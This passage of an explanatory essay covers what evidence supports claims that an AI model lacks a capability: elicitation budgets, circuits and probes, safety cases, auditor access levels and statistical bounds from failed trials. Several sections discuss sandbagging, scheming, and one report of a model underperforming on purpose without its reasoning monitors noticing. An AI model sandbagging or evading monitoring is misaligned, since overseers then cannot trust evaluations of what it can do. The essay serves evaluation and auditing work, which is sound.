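# Standards of evidence for claims that an AI model lacks a capability

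## What it means to say that a model lacks a capability

A negative-capability claim is a statement that an AI model does not or cannot do a particular task under specified conditions. Developers make such claims when they want to show that a model they are releasing could not, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help a novice build a weapon. The claim often supports a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. An external auditor may then have to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

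Most of the models at issue are large language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It writes a chat reply or a program by repeating that step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Because nobody writes those numbers by hand, a developer cannot look up whether the model has a given ability. Someone has to test the model from outside or study the computation inside it, and the evidence they need depends on what "it cannot do this" means.

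### Four claims behind one sentence

A Python string can start with either a single or a double quotation mark, but it must end with the same one. For example, the string in `print("hello` needs a double mark to close it, while the one in `print('hello` needs a single mark. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot close strings correctly. The report could mean several things.

| Claim | What it asserts about the quotation mark |
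|---|---|
| Not shown | In the tests that someone ran, the model did not close strings with the right mark. |
| Not elicitable | Nobody can get the model to do so within a stated budget. |
| No mechanism | Nothing inside the model registers which mark opened the string and carries that to the output. |
| Not used | The model contains such a mechanism, but does not use it in deployment. |

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or training. A developer's claim that a model lacks a capability is relative to an elicitation budget, which is the attempts, tools, data, computing power and expertise allowed for elicitation.

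It can be true that a test did not show a capability and false that the capability cannot be elicited. For example, a tester might give a model unfinished code, ask it to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two marks should come next, and find that it does no better than chance. A colleague might then give the model only the code, check the probabilities for the next token, and find that the correct mark is the more probable one every time. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a real case, in which Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing grammar. Asking models which of two sentences was better gave different and often worse results than checking which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The question also required the models to give explicit verdicts on grammar, which tracking grammar does not require.

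A model can also contain a mechanism that a modest effort will not bring out. If nearly all the code in its training data used double quotation marks, a strong tendency to write them might override a weaker process that tracks the opening mark, and a hundred prompts might not be enough to change that. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference. Their example is a set of small models that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). A general method for solving the problems had already formed while memorised answers were still lowering the test score.

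"Not elicitable" can also be false when "no mechanism" is true of the original weights. If the budget includes a thousand training examples, the training may build a mechanism that was not there before. If the model is given a tool that parses Python, the right mark can appear without the model tracking anything. Whether such cases count against the developer depends on what "the model" refers to. Mahran (2026) points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that one can draw the boundary around the bare weights, so that further training yields a different model, or around the deployed system with its prompt template and tools, so that a change to any of these yields a different system.

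Good test results do not show what mechanism a model uses. A model that closes every string with a double quotation mark would score 100% on a test containing only double-quoted strings, even if nothing inside it registers which mark opened the string.

"Not used" differs from the other senses because it implies that the mechanism exists. A model that can close strings correctly may run a shop's help desk, where code does not come up, or its output may pass through a program that rewrites it all with double quotation marks. The developer may then say, loosely, that the model does not do this. The claim is true only while those conditions last, and a help-desk customer can make it false by pasting in a line of Python.

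### What there is to find inside a model

"No mechanism" is a claim about the inside of the network, which in most language models uses a design called the transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, worked out how one small transformer closes strings, and their result can illustrate the parts of a transformer. They trained the model on Python code and forced most of its weights to be zero, which left fewer connections to trace.

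A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer reads from the list and adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, which *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes as a communication channel that the parts of the network share. Activations are the values the network computes as it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

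Neurons are small units, grouped in layers, that work on one token's position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of numbers from the residual stream and produces a single output that varies with the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that neurons can be hard to interpret because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many of them.

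Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. Heads and neurons are components, which are parts of a network that researchers can study separately.

In the model that Gao and colleagues studied, one early neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's activity to locate the opening of the string, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. This is a circuit, a set of components and connections said to produce a behaviour on a stated set of inputs. It has 12 nodes (neurons and the single channels through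 which components read and write) and 9 connections.

To check such an account, researchers use ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input and seeing what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ablation, which gives evidence about what would happen without a head, from observing which tokens the head attends to, which only describes what happened. When Gao and colleagues held everything outside their circuits at its average activity, the model could still do the tasks, a property researchers call faithfulness. When they ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell severely.

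Pruning means deleting components or weights. Gao and colleagues pruned to isolate a circuit, using a procedure that looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept task error below a target. Other researchers prune to remove a capability.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether some information can be read from them. For example, a probe might identify, from the residual stream at the end of an unfinished string, which quotation mark opened the string. This would show that the information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it.

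Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. An auditor can use it to bring out an ability that prompting did not reveal, but it is hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it during fine-tuning.

The quotation-mark circuit is about as clear as such results get, but it is still a positive finding about a limited set of inputs, strings that open right after a bracket. Ablating the circuit shows that the model relies on those 12 nodes to close such strings. It does not show that the rest of the network is unable to close a string that opens after an equals sign. The circuit's main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9, so deleting those components might disturb other behaviour as well.

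### Why absence is harder to show than presence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success in testing sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers elicited the model's best performance. Its main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a type of flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. A later project, Naptime, put different software around the same model, which then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times, 20 times the original rate.

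One success is enough to show that a model can do X, but the claim that it cannot do X covers every input and every reasonable method of elicitation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and testers can also vary the tools, the number of attempts and the training. Any test programme covers only a tiny fraction of these possibilities, so a report of failure means little without a description of what the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits this description a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on certain tasks in which a model acts through tools, where differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

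How much one success proves depends on the task. Barnett and Thiergart treat it as conclusive, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. Each is right about some tasks. A model won't write a working exploit by accident, but one that picks quotation marks at random will be right half the time. If the strings mix the two marks at random, a guessing model would get ten in a row right only once in 1,024 tries, so luck is no longer a serious explanation. A single failure is weak evidence of inability on any task, because it may come from ambiguous wording or from a script that misread the answer, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes.

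A model may also succeed at a task sometimes but not reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of solving a problem within a limit on computation. It sets a threshold near zero for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts falls between them. Nobody would call that a capability if the task were handling a quotation mark, but the same rate could be enough to matter for a harmful task. This is one reason for a claim that a model lacks a capability to state the success rate it rules out.

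More testing would help if the only problem were too little effort, but Mahran argues that behaviour alone cannot establish that a model lacks a distinction unless one assumes that the model cooperates. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, and a tester who can see the difference will notice. However, a model that can tell them apart can also answer both in the same way, so a failed test does not show whether the model lacks the distinction or is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability when tested.

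The theorem is about an idealised model that has no memory between questions and can follow any strategy its perception allows. Whether an actual model could keep up such a pretence is a separate, empirical question. Still, anyone who bases a safety case only on failed tests has to assume that the model was cooperating, and should state that assumption. Probes do not remove the problem entirely, because even if a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, the model may still distinguish them.

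The way a model works sometimes proves that it lacks a capability. Every deployed language model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. If a quoted string in a file runs past that limit, the opening quotation mark drops out of the input, and two files that differ only in that mark reach the model as identical text. The model can then only guess which file it was given, however the prompt is worded. This proof depends on what text reaches the model, so it doesn't require counting failures. It doesn't apply if the model has a tool that can search the whole file.

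For many purposes, an auditor does not need to prove that no possible method would elicit a capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at eliciting capabilities. The useful claim is then that the capability is "not elicitable" within a budget larger than the attackers'. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Meeting the standard is not enough for a system that acts on its own, because such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

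### Competence, performance and trying

These practical problems reflect an older question about what it means to have an ability. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky (1965), distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction so that it does not presuppose a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because they panic.

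A language model can fail at a task it is capable of, as a person can when they panic. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, which can run its internal computation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. One test sentence is about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", with the same weights and the same sentence.

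Testing conditions can also make comparisons between models and people misleading. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the humans got instructions and practice, while the models got neither. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

Researchers disagree about where to look for competence in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities the model assigns to strings of text, and counts its answers to prompts as performance. *XCOMPS* (2025), a benchmark of conceptual knowledge in several languages, treats probes of internal activations as a direct measure of competence. The choice can decide whether a negative claim holds. Suppose a model's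 probabilities favour neither of two possible closing quotation marks, yet a probe can read from its activations which one opened the string. The model then has the competence by the standard of *XCOMPS* but lacks it by the standard of string probabilities. The probe's standard seems too generous for an auditor, since information that never affects the output doesn't help the model close strings correctly. But given the probe's result, a developer should not say that the model has no trace of the distinction.

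The opposite mistake is to declare a capability absent because a search for one particular mechanism failed. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's method because it differs from the human one. They judge a method by whether it generalises to new cases.

Some philosophers define the ability to do something by whether a person would succeed if she tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up Harding and Sharadin's version for machine learning, in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model can count as trying, even without a will, if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, and one can test for that by changing the input. For example, suppose the task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. If a model is trying to do this, its answer should change when the opening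 double mark is replaced with a single one, but stay the same when the word inside the string is replaced. A model instructed to always write a double mark fails the first check, even if its answer to the original input was correct.

An auditor has reason to interpret some failures differently from others. A model that refuses a task or deliberately answers wrongly has not attempted it, so its failure is not evidence of what would happen if it did. Refusals are evidence about the model's willingness to do the task, and even ten thousand of them would not help an auditor determine whether it can.

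The conditional account has a problem with a model that training has stopped from ever trying. For example, a model might retain the mechanism for writing hate speech even though no prompt could get it to produce any. It may well be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do something no prompt will ever make it do. An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking for the narrower claims. "No mechanism" would be false of this model. "Not elicitable" would be true for a budget of prompts alone, but might be false if the budget included fine-tuning.

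## Stating the claim and agreeing what the auditor may inspect

The claim that a model "cannot carry out cyberattacks" leaves open which attacks the developer means, how hard anyone tried to get the model to perform one, and how often the model would have to succeed for the claim to be false. The auditor and the developer should settle these points before testing starts, because once the results are in, each can choose the reading that suits them. Some negative claims cannot be judged from outputs alone, so they also need to agree on what else the auditor may inspect.

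### A cyber claim that an auditor can check

The table rewrites the vague claim for an imaginary model, M. The numbers are only examples. In a real agreement they would depend on which attackers the developer is worried about.

| Term | What the developer claims about M |
|---|---|
| Task family | M gets the source code of a small network service written in C, which contains one memory flaw that M has not seen before, and access to a running copy on an isolated network. It succeeds if it retrieves a secret string from the running copy. |
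| Success threshold | M succeeds in under 1% of attempts, averaged over tasks that the auditor draws at random from the family. |
| Elicitation budget | Each attempt may use 2 million tokens, a command line and a debugger. Before the test, two security engineers spend 20 working days improving the prompts and software on separate practice tasks. Nobody fine-tunes M. |
| Model version | The exact weights that the developer plans to release, plus a version of the same model without refusal training. The claim covers both. |
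| Safeguards | Off. No filter blocks M's inputs or outputs. |
| Error level | If M's true success rate is 1% or more, the test has at most a 5% chance of leading the auditor to accept the claim. |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or earlier if the developer changes the weights or gives M new tools. |
| Refuting result | A method within the budget that succeeds in 1% or more of attempts on fresh tasks from the family. |

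This is a "not elicitable" claim. It allows for M succeeding now and then, and it does not cover what mechanisms M contains.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If M succeeds in 0.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success. A 1% limit might be acceptable for an attack that alerts the victim when it fails, but not for one that the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the target. M's average would also fall below 1% if it solved one task in 200 every time and never solved the others, so the auditor should ask for results task by task.

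Leaving fine-tuning out of the budget is reasonable only if the developer keeps the weights secret and does not let customers fine-tune M. If the developer published the weights, attackers could fine-tune M themselves, so the budget would have to include fine-tuning.

The 5% error level covers only random variation in the sampled tasks and attempts, not the chance that the engineers missed a better method or that small C programs poorly represent the software that attackers target. A test can also be inconclusive. If M fails 50 attempts out of 50, its true success rate could still be above 1%, so the auditor should neither accept the claim nor call it false.

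Published safety cases have left out several of these terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not say how long its argument would remain valid, which the reviewers thought was a serious gap because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument treats as absent.

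### Inability arguments in safety cases

A low success rate on a set of tasks does not by itself show that a model is safe. The inability argument, the part of a safety case that connects the two, is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), this must be true even if the system attempts to cause harm.

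*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability from two other arguments, drawing on a classification by Clymer and colleagues. A control argument is that the safeguards around a model prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. Balesni and colleagues drew up similar categories for AI agents that scheme. Goemans and colleagues consider inability the simplest and best understood of the three arguments, and in 2024 developers relied on it for most of their models, often without stating it explicitly.

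Their template applies the argument to cyberattacks. The developer starts with a scenario, such as a technically skilled person with no security expertise using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must extract a hidden string from a target system. To set the pass mark, testers measure how well people at different skill levels do without the model. The model counts as unable to help if it does not raise the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that the testers did enough to elicit the model's abilities.

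Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not follow from its evidence. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks, even when combined, might not measure real-world ability. A state attacker might fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities the testers do not have. One remedy is to leave a safety margin. If M fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, an attacker who gets somewhat more out of M than the testers did will probably still fail.

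The DeepMind case has a problem at an earlier step, where it links the capability to the harm. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so an AI would need stealth at the level of the best humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and causing the outage required access to a privileged update channel but no stealth. If they are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro could lack stealth entirely and still cause severe harm.

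The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The results on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, had the same weakness.

Inability arguments have lost support since 2024. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case to rely mainly on oversight and other controls. It concludes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone, and that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch. One such defeater is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed system a capability that the tested model lacked.

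A developer can also no longer assume that its model is unable to sandbag. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of this. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors of its written reasoning detecting it. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

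OpenAI no longer makes an inability argument about Astra for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, identifies it as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

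Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

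OpenAI had given an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower rating of High, which includes the negative claim that Sol is not at the Critical level. A few failed attacks could not establish that claim, although a few working ones were enough to support Astra's rating. In August, before the further tests, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The definition of Critical does not give a number for "many", a success rate or an elicitation budget, so an auditor asked to confirm Sol's rating would first have to set them.

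### Testing with and without safeguards

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. That argument needs different evidence from a claim that a model lacks a capability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber assistance on a set of prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. An auditor should not take the higher refusal rate as evidence that Astra is less capable of carrying out attacks, since OpenAI found it considerably more capable than Sol.

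An inability claim has to be tested with the safeguards off, and it must specify which ones. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Others are in the weights, because the model has been trained to refuse. OpenAI tested how Astra handles unsafe requests without the outside safeguards, but the model could still refuse. That setup suits a test of whether the model behaves safely, but in a test of ability, refusals would hide what the model can do.

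This is why the claim about M covers a version without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. Its weights differ slightly from the release version's, so it might be better or worse at the task for reasons unrelated to refusal. Testing both versions accounts for this possible difference.

Some writers count refusal as a form of inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports this by saying that safety training makes the system refuse in the scenarios tested. That support is too weak for the claim, because refusals in tested scenarios don't show what the model would do after someone modified it, and fine-tuning can remove them.

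Claims about a system with its safeguards on are still useful. A hospital buying a chatbot may care only about what the finished product does. But such a claim stops applying when the developer changes a filter or someone steals the weights, and it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### What each level of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what outside evaluators might receive. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time allowed for testing, then combines the three into Access Levels 1, 2 and 3.

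At Level 1, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, including its written reasoning. They can use helpful-only versions and earlier versions saved during training, and they can switch off the filters. They learn the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which tools the model has, and which hazardous topics its training data included.

At Level 2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it chooses tokens and see the probability of each token it produces. They receive a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would affect its output) and lets evaluators fine-tune the model towards any objective they choose. They also receive a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports.

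These levels can be matched to the four negative claims.

| Access | What it lets the auditor do | Negative claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sample answers, try prompts and tools, use a helpful-only version | "Not shown", and "not elicitable" on a budget without fine-tuning |
| Partial internals | Read token probabilities, fine-tune through the developer's interface | "Not elicitable" on a budget that includes fine-tuning |
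| Full weights and activations | Train probes, ablate components, trace circuits | "No mechanism", if the search is thorough enough |
| Training and deployment records | Check what the model learned from, which version is in use, and with which tools and filters | None alone, but "not used" depends on the deployment records |

Each increase in access makes new tests possible, but no level of access guarantees that a claim is true. An auditor with full weights may still miss a mechanism that exists. But weaker access can be enough to refute a stronger claim. If M closes quotation marks correctly on thousands of mixed examples, its outputs alone are good evidence against the claim that it has no mechanism for doing so.

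The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters to anyone who plans to use probes. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's activations as partial ("grey-box") access but leave it out of their Level 2 package. An auditor who agreed to Level 2 could fine-tune the model but not train a probe on its activations.

The claim that a mechanism is "not used" is unusual because it requires evidence from outside the model. Whether the deployed system uses the mechanism depends on its system prompt, tools and filters, and on what users ask for, so the auditor would ideally see usage logs. An auditor with the complete weights but no deployment records could not establish the claim.

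Training records help the auditor interpret test results. If the test tasks appeared in the training data, the model may have succeeded by recalling the answers. If the developer filtered out all material on a subject, a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, though it may still have learned about the subject from material the filter missed.

Evaluators rarely get this much access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and that as of January 2026 nobody outside a developer had tried full internal access on a closed model. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build suitable software around the model or repeat tests that went wrong. A model's failure in such a short evaluation might support "not shown", but it is weak evidence for "not elicitable".

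Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. They think Level 2 access is already feasible. More time can partly make up for shallower access, and vice versa. But a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find from outputs, however much the evaluator knows about the training data.

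### Whether behavioural tests can support a claim of absence

Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that its dangerous capabilities stay within limits. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that better behavioural testing will not be enough to provide this evidence. Their reason, which is close to Mahran's, is that outputs alone may not distinguish a model that hides an objective or a capability from one that lacks it. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to check a claim and the access outside evaluators have.

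One study examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks to see whether outside evaluators get enough access to check the claims involved. For each document, it recorded what developers must document or test, what would have to be true of the model for that to mean anything, what evidence the document accepts, and how much access that evidence assumes. It compared this with the access that groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely got in 2024 and 2025. The study rated a document green if that access is enough, amber if a special arrangement could close the gap, and red if checking the claim would take access that nobody has at scale. None of the 21 was green for all its claims.

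The coding involves a good deal of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They also depart from their own rule when rating California's law, SB 53. They record that the law accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence. Outside evaluators can already obtain these in some cases, so the rule would rate the law green or amber. They rate it red because they believe such evidence cannot establish the claims. That may be correct, but it is the conclusion they are arguing for, so the red rating does not independently support it.

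They also concede that behavioural evidence is often adequate for "narrow capability bounds" and other properties that testers can break down into specific checks, which matters for the claim about M. Their examples of claims that it cannot support are mostly about hidden objectives and deception. In a table of claim types, they rate behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present, but the table has no entry for showing that one is absent.

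Their proposed remedy would not fill that gap either. They suggest a trial in which a developer supports a claim with a probe, an ablation result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A successful trial would show that the model has a mechanism for refusing and acquired it during safety training, but the model might still have the knowledge needed to help.

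Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI lab backed by the technology company Aurionpro. siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* identifies Sankarapu as chief executive of Arya.ai, another Aurionpro company, which offers tools for explaining model outputs. They therefore have a commercial interest in regulators asking for evidence from inside models. That interest is a reason to check their coding closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

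The main reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that regulators do not need certainty. Aviation and medicine rely on tests that put a limit on the probability of failure, and a safety case could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, while nobody yet knows the comparable limits for frontier AI.

For misuse by people, the reply seems right because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers only need to outdo the likely attackers. If two engineers with 20 days and a helpful-only version cannot bring out M's ability, a less well-equipped attacker probably cannot either, even if M is sandbagging. This would not hold if M recognised tests and performed better for attackers. Goemans and colleagues also regard sandbagging as less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse.

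Seth and Sankarapu's argument is much stronger when the concern is what the model might do on its own initiative, because outdoing human attackers is then not enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly thought that behavioural tests alone could not provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision in the DeepMind case.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed provisions on outside evaluation among the rules considered here. It requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least Level 1. By their account, the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, several times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received. Evaluation teams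 should also get the system prompt, training data and earlier test results where these are relevant to the risk.

The Code requires signatories to let outsiders study the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards as part of monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is sensible, but a developer could dispute it. They also cite the AEF-1 standard, which calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access whenever a model's users can fine-tune it.

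California requires less. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require an outside audit before release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it.

If the law does not guarantee access, the auditor has to negotiate it, and the developer may refuse. A refusal should narrow what the developer can claim. A developer that will not let outsiders examine M's activations can still ask the auditor to confirm that M succeeds in under 1% of attempts, but not that M contains no mechanism for writing exploits.

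## Judging failures on behavioural tests

Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 attempts at a kind of task and the model fails every time. The auditor cannot conclude that the model never succeeds, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 300 too. The failures do make a high success rate implausible, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still plausibly be.

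### The limit that a run of failures sets

Let p be the model's true success rate on each attempt, and assume that attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If p were 0.1%, it would be about 74%. Observing 300 straight failures is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 2% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

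The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact binomial limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate, p, is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 failures, the bound is 0.99%. A shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the bound at about 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

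| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A 95% limit means that if the true rate were at the limit or higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit.

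If the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99^1000) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the true rate must be below about 1 in 19,500, and supporting that claim takes about 58,000 consecutive failures. Running that many attempts is impractical for long tasks. At 2 million tokens per attempt, the budget in the cyber claim about M, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 could take 600 billion tokens.

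The same method works when the model sometimes succeeds. The upper limit is then the true success rate at which the model would have a 5% chance of doing as badly as it did, or worse. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, reports a test in which the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a success rate below 20% would help to rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which the card describes as below the threshold but close to it. But a model with a true rate of 20% would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time, and the 95% upper limit is 28%. The result would have supported a true rate below 20% at the 95% level only if the model had succeeded in at most 2 of the 30 trials.

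The auditor also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose M's true rate is 1% and the auditor plans 299 attempts, the fewest that can support a limit of 1%. There is a 5% chance that M fails them all and the auditor wrongly accepts the claim. If the auditor responds to a success by blaming a glitch and running a fresh set of 299, the chance of wrongly accepting the claim rises to nearly 10%.

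### Linked attempts and the wrong prompts

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. A model set to always choose its most probable token will give much the same answer each time if the auditor sends it one prompt 300 times. A debugger that crashes on start-up can also cause 300 failures that have nothing to do with the model.

Repeating a few tasks causes a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose M always solves one task in 50 and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 2%, so a claim that it is under 1% is false. An auditor who draws 10 tasks and makes 30 attempts at each has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. One who makes a single attempt at each of 300 tasks has a 0.2% chance. The first auditor's sample size in the formula is 10, not 300, which gives an upper limit of 26%. Repeated attempts help find tasks that a model solves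 occasionally, but they can't replace a large number of different tasks.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of prompts and tasks the auditor sampled from. If one prompt in 1,000 in that mixture uses a certain trick, and M succeeds on those prompts and fails on all others, its success rate on the mixture is 0.1%, so 300 failures would be unsurprising. But an attacker who knows the trick will use it in every prompt and succeed every time. Failures on ordinary prompts, however many, don't set a limit on that attacker's success rate unless the auditor has reason to think the sample includes the prompts attackers would choose.

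### Estimating rates too low to observe

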